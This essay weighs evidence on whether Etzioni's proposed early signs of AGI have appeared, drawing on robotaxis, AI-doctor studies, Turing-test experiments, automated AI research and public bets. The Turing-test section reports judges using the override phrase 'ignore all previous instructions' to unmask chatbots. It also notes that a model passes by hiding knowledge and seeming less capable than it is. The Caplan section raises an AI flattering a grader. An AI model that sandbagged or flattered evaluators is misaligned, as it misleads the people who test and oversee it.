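The sign is also far from being met if it requires driverless cars to replace human drivers on a large scale. Waymo added about 50 million miles to its safety data between April and June 2026, a rate of 200 million a year. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's cars drive roughly one mile in 15,000. If the company reaches the 20,000 cars it reportedly wants by the end of 2027, and each drives as much as its cars do now, its share would be about one mile in 3,000.

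Local effects may come sooner. A union in Atlanta says that Waymo is lowering the pay of Uber and Lyft drivers (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). But Lyft's chief financial officer expects driverless taxis to take "a long time" to grow meaningfully because of hardware, regulation, day-to-day operations and public hostility to AI (Sriram, *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*).

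Etzioni's driving sign, as he worded it, has not been met. He explicitly refused to count limited services, so the reading closest to his own requires cars to drive anywhere a person can. The crash record is the best evidence that the sign has appeared, but the cars still can't handle some places and situations, which is the best evidence against it.

### Brooks's bound on AGI

A year before Etzioni asked what people should conclude if cars could drive themselves, Rodney Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) that AGI would not arrive before machines could drive, since an AGI could certainly drive a car. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, had recently said that driverless cars would spread over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far away, and probably much further, because he considered driving "a very low bound".

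This is one of the clearest uses of a necessary sign in the debate. The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on Urmson's dates. A reader found other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by 30 to 50 years of gradual growth. Brooks replied that the longer period referred to Level 5 cars. But the words he had quoted were about how long the cars would take to come into general use, which depends on factories, prices and laws as well as ability. A machine might be able to drive anywhere twenty years before most cars were driverless, and during those years self-driving would give no reason to rule out AGI.

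The forecast also assumes part of what Brooks wanted to prove. If AGI arrived in 2035, it could drive that year, and anybody who had predicted Level 5 cars for 2050 would be wrong. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 therefore has no reason to accept the later date for cars. Brooks's argument does show that AGI has not arrived as long as machines cannot drive as flexibly as people. It can't show how far away AGI is without a reliable forecast of when machines will drive that well.

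Elon Musk had predicted that in 2020 there would be a million Teslas that could drive without anybody paying attention. Brooks correctly predicted that there would be no driverless Tesla taxis at the end of that year. To count, a taxi service had to have no human safety drivers, carry members of the public who chose the destination and paid, and operate on ordinary streets with human drivers on them. When Brooks wrote, no company had met even the first condition. Waymo's service now meets all three, but Brooks also wrote that passengers must be able to go anywhere a current taxi goes, and Waymo still cannot take them to Los Angeles International Airport.

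*Five new technology predictions for the next decade* adds to a public list of forecasts that Brooks began on 1 January 2018 and has scored every 1 January since. The original predictions concern self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel. Each says that something will happen by a given year, won't happen before a given year, or won't happen before 2050, when Brooks will be 95. In January 2025 he also checked what car-industry executives had predicted in 2017 about fully autonomous cars, and found that every prediction that had come due had failed.

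In the same scorecard, Brooks introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he had predicted but depend on human help that the companies do not advertise. He argued that in 2018 a "self-driving car" meant one that needed no human input after it was told where to go. By 2025, people used the term for any car with nobody in the driver's seat, even if remote staff were helping it.

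His objection is reasonable, since a car that needs help is less capable than one that doesn't. But because he introduced the category seven years into the contest and is the only judge, he can avoid conceding a point. A limit set in advance, such as one request for help per 10,000 miles, would have prevented this.

Brooks was also too pessimistic about safety. He wrote in the 2025 scorecard that real data did not support the promise of safer cars. The insurers' study, which used data from before he wrote, contradicts him, at least for Waymo.

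### How much help the cars get

When a Waymo's software can't work out how to proceed, the car can request advice from a remote worker. The worker might tell the car to go around a truck that is not going to move, but doesn't steer or brake. In January 2025, Brooks cited reports that driverless cars received such help every one or two miles. Waymo said in early 2026 that it had only 70 remote assistants for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*.

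These figures are hard to reconcile. Waymo's cars drove almost four million miles a week in the spring of 2026, so at one request for help every two miles, they would have made nearly two million requests a week. Even if all 70 assistants had worked around the clock, each would have had to handle a request every 22 seconds. The cars probably needed help much less often by then, although Waymo may have other staff who do similar work under a different job title.

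A few remote workers can support a fleet of self-driving cars only if the cars don't all need help at once. In December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to much of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat each dead light as a four-way stop, but many froze and asked for help, which overwhelmed the remote staff. Cars stood still for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. These details come from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarizes a Fast Company investigation. Human drivers also cope badly with blackouts, but they don't depend on a shared remote staff.

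Brooks's new forecast about driving runs to 1 January 2036, and its key measure is the rate of human intervention. He expects this rate to determine whether driverless taxis are profitable, and he thinks only Waymo and Zoox will matter in deciding whether self-driving cars succeed or are abandoned in the United States. He did not predict whether the cars will succeed or say what rate would be low enough, so the forecast could hardly fail unless another company, such as Tesla, came to dominate. It is much weaker than his 2019 prediction about Tesla. But the intervention rate is a better measure of intelligence than the crash rate, because it shows how often a car meets a situation it can't work out for itself.

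### What an AI doctor would have to do

People have made predictions about AI doctors before. After its Watson program won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM said it would help build an assistant for physicians that might be available within 18 months. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of current machine learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better within five years. Brooks recalled both episodes in his scorecard and pointed out that the world now needs more radiologists than ever. Radiologists use AI to read images, but that is only part of their job.

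Etzioni's AI doctor would have to "interview patients, consider complications, consult other doctors, and more", in a passage reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Why AI doctors could signal the arrival of superintelligent robots*. He also wanted it to cope with the unexpected. Researchers have tested some of these abilities much more thoroughly than others.

The best-known test of interviewing involved AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Tao Tu and colleagues had actors play patients in 159 scenarios and type their complaints to either AMIE or one of 20 primary-care doctors, without knowing which. AMIE diagnosed the cases more accurately, and specialists rated its consultations higher on 30 of 32 measures. The setting favored AMIE, since doctors do not usually work by typing to strangers and could not see or examine the patient. The actors also knew what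 was wrong with the patients they played.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested whether language models help ordinary people with medical decisions. They gave 1,298 members of the British public short descriptions of a medical problem and asked what the condition might be and where to seek care. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one only about a third of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the answer. A good doctor prevents this by asking follow-up questions, so the study suggests that general-purpose chatbots were much better at diagnosing from a full description than at interviewing a patient. It tested models from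 2024, and newer ones may do better.

The most striking results on weighing complications come from written cases. In 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game. The player starts with a short description, asks questions, orders tests at a price, and commits to a diagnosis. Their system got 80% right, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors were not allowed to look anything up or ask a colleague, which they would do with a patient like this. The journal also selects cases because they are unusual and have a known answer, whereas most patients in a clinic have something common and the doctor has to notice the one who does not.

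Microsoft's system had something like colleagues, because it prompted a language model to play a panel of doctors with different jobs, one of whom argued against the leading diagnosis. This may well improve the answer, but it is different from calling a surgeon who has seen the patient and disagrees.

In real clinics, AI has mostly assisted clinicians. Robert Korom and his coauthors studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on an OpenAI model that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Compared with a simulation, this is stronger evidence that AI can be useful to patients, but weaker evidence that it can do a doctor's job, because a human examined each patient and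 made every decision.

Handling the unexpected is the hardest part to test, because researchers have already anticipated any scenario they write. The best evidence would be a long period in which an AI dealt with every patient who came in and nobody removed the difficult cases first, but none of these studies tried that.

Governments have started, on a very small scale, to let AI treat patients without a doctor. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances, and doctors check the first renewals in each class of drug. A human has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the prescription, so renewing it requires few of the abilities on Etzioni's list.

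The AI-doctor sign is partly met. AI systems can conduct a scripted interview and reason about a written case at least as well as many doctors. There is much less evidence that they can manage a clinic's unselected patients without a human, which is what Etzioni described.

### Whether the skills needed general intelligence

Etzioni chose driving and medicine because he thought each would require understanding people and coping with surprises. Driving in selected cities turned out to require less. Waymo managed it with expensive sensors, detailed maps and remote staff, and its system can only drive. This is close to the case in which engineers produce one of the proposed signs by narrow methods, so Waymo's success should only slightly raise anyone's estimate that AGI is near.

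But Etzioni may have been right about the problems that remain. A hidden police officer, a flooded street and a half-closed freeway are difficult because the driver has to understand the situation. Waymo might solve such problems one at a time until few are left, which would take the narrow approach further. If the number of problems keeps growing as the cars reach new places, that would support his view that human-level driving needs something more general.

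In medicine, by contrast, Google and Microsoft have built their systems on language models that can also write programs and translate letters, with extra training or instructions for medical work. If such a system became a competent doctor, it would be better evidence of generality than a driverless taxi, since much of its ability would come from a model not designed only for medicine.

Law can also delay a sign after the ability exists, as Englander said safety concerns could. Waymo has tested its cars in Philadelphia since July 2025, but is not allowed to run them there without a human behind the wheel. It had no driverless public service in the Northeast as of October 2026, and tests in Atlanta and Dallas lasted 14 to 15 months before rides began, according to PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year* (2026). California's freeway ban differs because the regulator acted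 after the cars had failed.

Medicine leaves even more room for such a delay. A doctor needs a license, and a hospital that lets an AI act alone must consider who will pay when it harms someone. It may be cheaper to have a doctor sign every decision, even if the doctor almost never changes one. Outsiders couldn't tell such an AI from one that needed supervision. Etzioni didn't specify whether an AI doctor must have the legal authority to act alone or only the ability. If it must have the authority, and the law grants it four years after the AI has the ability, a sign that was supposed to come six years before AGI would leave only two years to prepare.

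## Has it happened? Conversation tests and machines that frame their own learning problems

Etzioni's other two signs are a limited Turing test and a machine that formulates its own learning problems. No regulator has to approve a machine before it chats with somebody or decides what to learn next, so these signs depend less on law than driving and medicine do, and more on what people accept as proof.

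### How Winograd schemas fell

Etzioni took his question about the trophy from a test that AI had beaten three months before his article appeared.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, which he thought was hard to grade and easy to game. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In Terry Winograd's original example from 1972, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated it. The machine sees one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and chooses between two answers. Guessing scores 50%, and so does a fixed rule like always choosing the nearest noun, because it gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong.

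The designers tried to exclude other shortcuts too. They ruled out a pair in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. They also ruled out one in which a racecar passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the first collection in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour.

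At a Winograd Schema Challenge contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. In 2018 a system scored 57.1% on the standard collection of questions, the first to beat chance on the full set. The best score reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, close to what people get. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives these dates. Several of its authors had built or promoted the test.

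They also help to judge a panelist's prediction to Yudkowsky that no technique would reach 80 or 90% within two years. If the conference was the January 2017 meeting, the deadline was January 2019. A system scored 89% on a related set of schemas in June 2019, so the panelist would have been right by about five months.

The language model that reached 90.1% was trained on a huge amount of text and then on tens of thousands of similar sentences. The test's designers had assumed that a machine would need to know about sizes and containers to work out what didn't fit, because people seem to use that knowledge. The model could instead learn patterns in how people write about trophies, suitcases and thousands of other things.

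Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge was easy for humans and easy to mark, as intended, but had failed to measure common sense. One of them was the skeptic Gary Marcus. The suspicion that skeptics set a test, lost, and then declared it worthless is partly right, since the designers had expected a machine that passed to have common sense. But others had warned the designers long before any machine came close. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever brute-force methods for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether a system that passed would really convince them of its intelligence. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge with enough resources, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when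 he built the system that scored 72.5%.

*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reaches the same conclusion. It compares the challenge to the Turing test because a machine can exploit weaknesses in both without human-level intelligence.

There was also some direct evidence that the systems lacked common sense. Researchers collected correct and incorrect explanations of the schemas and found that systems that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation. Levesque's group had considered asking for explanations from the start, but had no clear way to grade them. Kocijan and colleagues admitted that if the test had required explanations, they would probably be writing about how hard it was to mark them.

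A system also soon did well on a harder version, WinoGrande, scoring 91.2%. Paid online workers wrote its roughly 44,000 sentences, and a filter removed questions that a simple program could answer from word associations. Some of the questions were poor. One described tables as round and tablecloths as square, then asked which were square.

This assessment of AI's common sense dates from 2022, and newer models may have much more of it. A high Winograd score can't show that they do, because systems that apparently lacked common sense scored just as well.

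### The trophy and the SAT

The trophy question is now a particularly bad test. Language models could answer it by 2022, as Kocijan and colleagues acknowledged, but hundreds of articles had quoted the sentence by then, so a model's web training data almost certainly included both the question and its answer. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints another of these questions, Etzioni's own, about whether a jumbo jet would fit through a window. A new question would be a better test of a current system. For example, a tester could ask whether a cello would fit in a dishwasher, and then what would happen if somebody took the racks out.

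Etzioni's harder test was the SAT. He said in 2020 that nobody would want to rely on GPT-3 for it. Less than three years later, in March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on reading and writing and 700 out of 800 on mathematics, ahead of roughly nine in ten test takers. OpenAI ran the exam itself.

Etzioni also wanted the test to include the essay questions. The College Board, which runs the SAT, stopped offering the essay to most students in 2021, so the exam he described is now rare. The closest result in OpenAI's report is for the writing section of the GRE, an exam for graduate school admissions. GPT-4 scored 4 out of 6, which is about average. Etzioni told Stanford HAI that the essay should be coherent and not just sound coherent, and it takes a careful grader to tell the difference.

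He also wanted the machine to make the same mistakes as humans. This makes sense in an imitation game, but it is strange in an intelligence test, since a machine could fail by getting everything right. The SAT also has the weakness that made the Winograd schemas fail as a test. A teenager's score is evidence of how she reasons because she hasn't read every practice book in print, but a machine may have.

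### Judges who picked the machine

For decades, chatbots did badly in formal Turing tests. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs tried to fool expert judges, never awarded its grand prize and ended in 2020, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023).

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) report the best recent experiments in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. A judge uses a split screen to exchange text messages with a human and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes must say which is the human. This is harder for the machine than a test with only one partner, because the judge can compare the two directly and knows that exactly one is human. In earlier tests of this kind, judges caught older language models more than 90% of the time.

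Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from an online platform, who took turns as judge and human witness in 1,023 games. Some models received only basic instructions, which included some recent news and the goal of convincing the judge that they were human. Others also received a persona, a description of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could recognize an obvious machine.

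| System | Persona | Judges chose it as the human (5 minutes) | Judges chose it as the human (15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | — |
| GPT-5 | Yes | — | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | — |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | — |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | — |

A machine that nobody could tell from a human would score 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored higher, meaning judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. The 15-minute games, with 205 new participants, addressed the complaint that five minutes is too short to find anything out. The median conversation had 22 messages, compared with 8 in the short games, but judges still did no better than chance at telling the two language models from humans.

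Without the persona, the models did much worse, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen replied that every program needs some instructions and that a company could train the same behavior into a model. That is a good reply to the claim that the machine didn't really pass, but it leaves open how much of the success was due to the people who wrote the persona.

The judges also asked few difficult questions. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this. If a witness didn't know something, that was one of the better clues that it was human. To do well on the test, a model therefore has to hide much of what it knows and seem less capable than it is.

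In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), Bergen said that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. It may only measure how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human. Some judges took ELIZA for a person because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen suggested that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

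A machine can also "pass" more easily in a small study, because it passes if the judges do not do significantly better than chance. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish test in which the researchers had expected local language and culture to give the machine away. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model met the criterion they had set in advance. But judges who could pick correctly 60% of the time would do this badly in about one in five studies of this size. GPT-4.5's 73%, from 254 games, does not have this problem.

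*Who are you?* (2026) explains that Turing started from a party game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether a judge would be wrong as often with a machine in the man's place. He did not set the 50% mark, and his better-known figures of five minutes and 70% were a prediction about the year 2000. Because he left so much open, people can agree on every result in the table and still disagree about whether a machine has passed. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, sorts them into those who think language models passed and are intelligent, those who think they passed but are not intelligent, and those who think they did not pass. Others want to stop comparing AI with humans. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* that objects to measuring AI by how well it imitates, matches or replaces a human.

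Etzioni's conversation sign was much less demanding than a Turing test with a persona. He asked for a "substantive dialogue on a rich topic" with something like Alexa, and the machine did not have to hide what it was. The best evidence that the sign has been met is that a few minutes of conversation no longer expose an AI, even when the judge can compare it with a person. Etzioni thought they would expose it quickly. The best evidence against is that most of those conversations were small talk, and that he never defined "substantive". The missing definition could have made the sign undecidable in 2020, when assistants could barely keep to a subject. The sign has now been met, because current chatbots can discuss Napoleon's invasion of Russia for an hour, answer objections and return to an earlier point. They make mistakes, but so would most people who tried.

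### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

Mitchell Kapor's 2002 bet with Ray Kurzweil uses a much harder test. Kapor expected computers to fail it because they lack a feeling for subtle human experiences and emotions. The money goes to the winner's charity.

The rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), require three human judges. Each interviews four candidates, one computer and three humans, by text for two hours apiece. This makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial. The computer has to do two things:

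- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human
- do at least as well as two of the three humans when the judges rank all four from least to most human, taking the median of the three ranks each candidate receives

A committee of three picks the judges and writes the detailed procedures. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or appoint someone, and those two members choose the third. Kapor's side can therefore argue for judges who know how language models fail, whereas Jones and Bergen used students and paid online participants. A two-hour interview also gives a judge time to teach the candidate a new game, change the subject and return to the game an hour later. Success over fifteen minutes is encouraging for Kurzweil, but it doesn't show how a machine would do in such an interview.

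The persona, on the other hand, would be perfectly legal. The rules let every candidate invent a life story.

A session has at least three trials, but the rules, though otherwise strict, don't set how many the computer must pass. The committee's decision on this could affect the result more than another year of progress in AI. Suppose the judges can't tell the four candidates apart, so each ranks them at random and calls only the lowest one a machine. The computer would pass a single trial 56% of the time. Over three trials, its chance of success would be about 92% if it needed one pass, 59% if it needed two, and 18% if it needed all three.

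Another advantage for Kurzweil is that he can call for a session before 2029 if he raises the money. He wins the bet if any session succeeds before the end of that year, so he can fail one and still win.

The definition of a human may also cause trouble. The rules exclude anyone whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, including through "the use of an external computer". This was presumably meant for cyborgs in 2002, but a literal reading in 2029 might exclude anyone who thinks with the help of a chatbot.

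Kurzweil declined to claim victory in June 2014, when the organizers of an event at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. He replied that five-minute chats were likely to fool naïve judges, The Daily Dot reported. He talked to Eugene himself and found that it lost track of the conversation and repeated itself word for word. According to *How Hard Should the Turing Test Be?*, from the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, he expects a long period of doubtful claims before a machine really passes.

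At a conference in San Francisco in April 2026, Kurzweil said that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, although its definition might be vague (이, 2026, *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*). Forecasters on Metaculus put his chance of winning at 85% (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). On a separate Metaculus question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median date was May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds before 2030. The forecasts may differ because the tests have different rules or because different people answered.

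No result so far comes from a session under the bet's rules, so Kurzweil's test is not met.

### Who sets the problem

Bergen told Dolan that the models could appear human but were less able to work out for themselves what appearing human would take. Somebody had to write the persona, which turned the vague goal of passing for human into instructions about slang and shyness. Etzioni's remaining sign is a machine that does this kind of work itself. John Etchemendy, who interviewed Etzioni, called it the best of the four signs.

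Etzioni wanted a program that could decide "this is something I want to learn", label the data and write the loss function. Researchers have automated several of these tasks, though usually one at a time.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles and had a language model use them to judge which of two answers was less harmful. These judgments replaced human labels as training data. In *Eureka* (2023), Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues trained simulated robots with reward functions written by GPT-4, which score how well a robot is doing. GPT-4's reward functions worked better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

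In *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, a language model came closer to choosing what to learn. It invented programming puzzles for itself and earned the most credit for those it could solve only occasionally, a bit like the teenager who notices she needs to work on parallel parking. But the researchers had already decided to teach it to reason about programs, and had set the kinds of puzzles it could invent and how it would earn credit.

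The newest evidence comes from AI systems that work on AI research. It is relevant because much of a machine-learning researcher's job is to formulate learning problems, though the model that sets the problem may not be the one that learns.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that a human had to step in on more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours.

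Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, an estimate of the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Both companies measured their own systems, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. They may be right, but each has a commercial reason to show rapid progress, and outsiders can't easily check the results.

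Outsiders have tested this on a much smaller scale. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors read the results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with an OpenAI model ended similarly. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors may be harsh judges of a machine's answer to their own question. The agents had an easier task than the one Etzioni's sign requires, because humans had supplied the questions.

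Etzioni's sign breaks down into six steps:

| Step | In the driving example | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what is worth learning | She wants to be independent of her parents | People |
| Choose specific targets | She needs to get better at parallel parking | Machines within limits that people set; otherwise people |
| Collect and label data | "The angle was wrong this time" | Machines for many tasks, often from written guidelines |
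| Define success | Park between two cars without touching either | Machines, when people describe the task |
| Practice | She drives at weekends | Machines |
| Judge the result and revise the plan | She takes her instructor's advice about mirrors | Both; people decide what counts as good research |

The sign is partly met. Machines have done most of the middle steps, in some cases better than experts. But people still choose the goal and often have to step in when the work goes wrong, and no public test shows one system doing all six steps in an unfamiliar field.

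This sign bears more directly on AGI than the other three, because a system that could set up its own training in any field could move from driving to medicine by itself, and there are few narrow ways to fake that ability. Such a system might also shorten the time left to prepare, because it could work on its own successor.

This sign is also the hardest to score, partly because nobody knows how much a person may say to the machine. If any human request disqualifies it, the sign may never appear, since a machine gets its goals from its makers in one way or another. If a request as specific as "train a model to sort these X-rays" is acceptable, machines may have shown the sign already. A sensible limit lies between the two. For example, it would allow a case where someone asks a system to help a clinic run better, and the system discovers that it can't read the clinic's old handwritten records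 and trains itself to do so.

Percentages don't settle this either, because Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's research by handling many projects whose purpose people had chosen, or by choosing the purpose of a few. Only the second would be much like Etzioni's teenager. Also, anybody in Phoenix can watch a driverless car, but a machine that plans its own training does it inside a company's data center, where the public can't see it.

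Independent examiners could run a fair test by giving a system a job that its makers had not prepared it for, with a fixed amount of computing power but no data set or measure of success. The system would have a month to train itself. The examiners would then compare it with an untouched copy on tasks they had kept secret, and read the system's logs to see whether a person had helped.

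## How three finished bets were worded and settled

Etzioni could leave his signs vague because nobody stood to lose money over them, but bettors have to agree on a deadline and a pass mark. Three bets from 2022 and 2023 show how well such agreements work. Two are over, and the third formally runs until 2029, though the skeptic admitted within months that he would probably lose.

### Caplan's economics exams

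Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, likes to bet against dramatic predictions. He had won all 23 bets that had come due when The Guardian interviewed him for *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023). In the winter of 2022–23, his colleague Alex Tabarrok told him that AI could already beat most of their students. Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D.

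Matthew Barnett, who studied trends in AI at the research group Epoch AI, offered to bet that this would change. Caplan set out the terms in *AI Bet!* in January 2023. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade it like one of his students. The AI gets one attempt at each exam. Barnett wins $500 if it earns an A or A− on at least five of the six; otherwise, Caplan wins $500. Barnett paid his stake in advance.

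Caplan thought at least 95% of new technologies promised far more than they delivered, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. One reader replied that someone who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that matters.

OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. It scored 73 on the same midterm, where an A started at 60, and would have come fourth in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year and a B in three years. He wondered whether GPT-4 had learned the answers from his blog, where he had published them. Friends assured him that it hadn't, but he tested it again with an exam from a course he had never taught before. In April, Caplan reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

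In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me," but he did not concede. He still gave himself a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck, and inflation was reducing the value of what he would have to pay. The Guardian's interviewer told him that an AI had already earned As on five of his six exams, but it had taken only two. The criterion as first worded is partly met, since the AI earned As on both of those exams but has not taken the other four.

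Caplan's estimate was sensible. An AI with a 90% chance of an A on each exam would get at least five As out of six 89% of the time, leaving him an 11% chance of winning. An AI with a 50% chance on each exam would get five As only 11% of the time. Requiring five As is therefore a fairly good way to tell whether an AI can reliably earn As or was just lucky.

The grading is less secure. Barnett writes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he had run GPT-4 on the first midterm himself and graded it at 66. GPT-4 gave the two men different answers, calling one statement true for Barnett and false for Caplan. But the men also graded differently, particularly on the two long questions, where Barnett gave 17 points out of 40 and Caplan gave 32. Each marked against his own financial interest. If GPT-4's answers had been slightly weaker, though, the difference in grading could have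 decided whether it got an A.

The terms let Barnett appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist both men accept, if he thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair. That economist can throw out the exam and substitute an earlier one. Tabarrok had already sided with Barnett on how good AI was at economics, but Caplan presumably trusts him.

Even a fair grade partly measures how well the AI knows Caplan. GPT-4 lost 5 of 15 points on a question about universal basic income, partly because it didn't say that the real purpose of an experiment would be to show supporters that the policy is misguided. Some readers thought this tested agreement with Caplan's politics, and one wondered whether the next AI would do better by flattering the grader. Another joked that studies show little overlap between what AIs do in school and the skills they need on the job, which is close to what Caplan has long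 said about human students.

### Seven events at even odds

Barnett had taken the skeptical side of an earlier bet. A 2022 post had given AI a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, another researcher who studies AI trends, called this strongly overstated in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven events would occur by 1 January 2026. Two people accepted. A third person, who had hoped to join them, said the stake was $1,000.

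The prediction market question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?* preserves the bet's exact wording. Four of the events were tests. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, APPS is a set of programming problems, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the hardest mathematics contest for school students.

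| Event | Evidence by 1 January 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% on every MMLU subject | GPT-4 averaged 86% in March 2023, but strong models stayed below 80% in virology | Not met |
| A training run for one model that used more than 10³⁰ operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion from cloud vendors | xAI trained Grok 3 on roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, before February 2025 | Undecidable as worded |
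| More than 90% on MATH without a calculator | A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 91% in May 2024 | Met |
| More than 80% of competition-level APPS problems right on the first try | AI companies had largely moved to newer programming tests | Undecidable as worded |
| A gold medal for the IMO Grand Challenge, on questions the AI had not seen | OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores in July 2025 | Partly met |
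| A robot that reliably washes dishes, unloads a dishwasher and stacks a cabinet, breaking nothing and taking less than 120% of a human's time | Companies showed robots doing parts of this, slowly or with human help | Not met |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Volunteers' logs showed drivers stepping in far more often | Not met |

Both men conceded before any of the seven events had clearly occurred. Barnett announced in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and he conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett explained that he had underestimated how fast AI would progress and had not thought carefully about the milestones. If he had extended the existing trends, he would have seen that he was going to lose unless progress slowed a lot.

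The list also made the bet harder for the skeptics to win than it looked. If the seven events were independent and each had the same probability *q*, the chance that at most one occurred would be (1 − *q*)⁷ + 7*q*(1 − *q*)⁶. Even odds would then be fair if *q* were about 23%, and if *q* were 50%, the skeptics would win only one time in 16. But the events were not independent, since one much better model could pass several of the tests at once. This dependence helps the skeptics if most of the events are likely, because it raises the chance that nearly all the events fail together.

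If Barnett and Besiroglu had held out, they could have argued in January 2026 that they had won. Only the MATH result clearly met its criterion. One more event had to count for them to lose, and each candidate had a problem.

The MMLU threshold was nearly unreachable because of errors in the test itself. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports errors in more than half of the virology questions checked. A model that knew virology perfectly would lose marks wherever the answer key was wrong. The bettors meant to test for broad knowledge, but the wording "all tasks" made the result depend on the least accurate of 57 answer keys.

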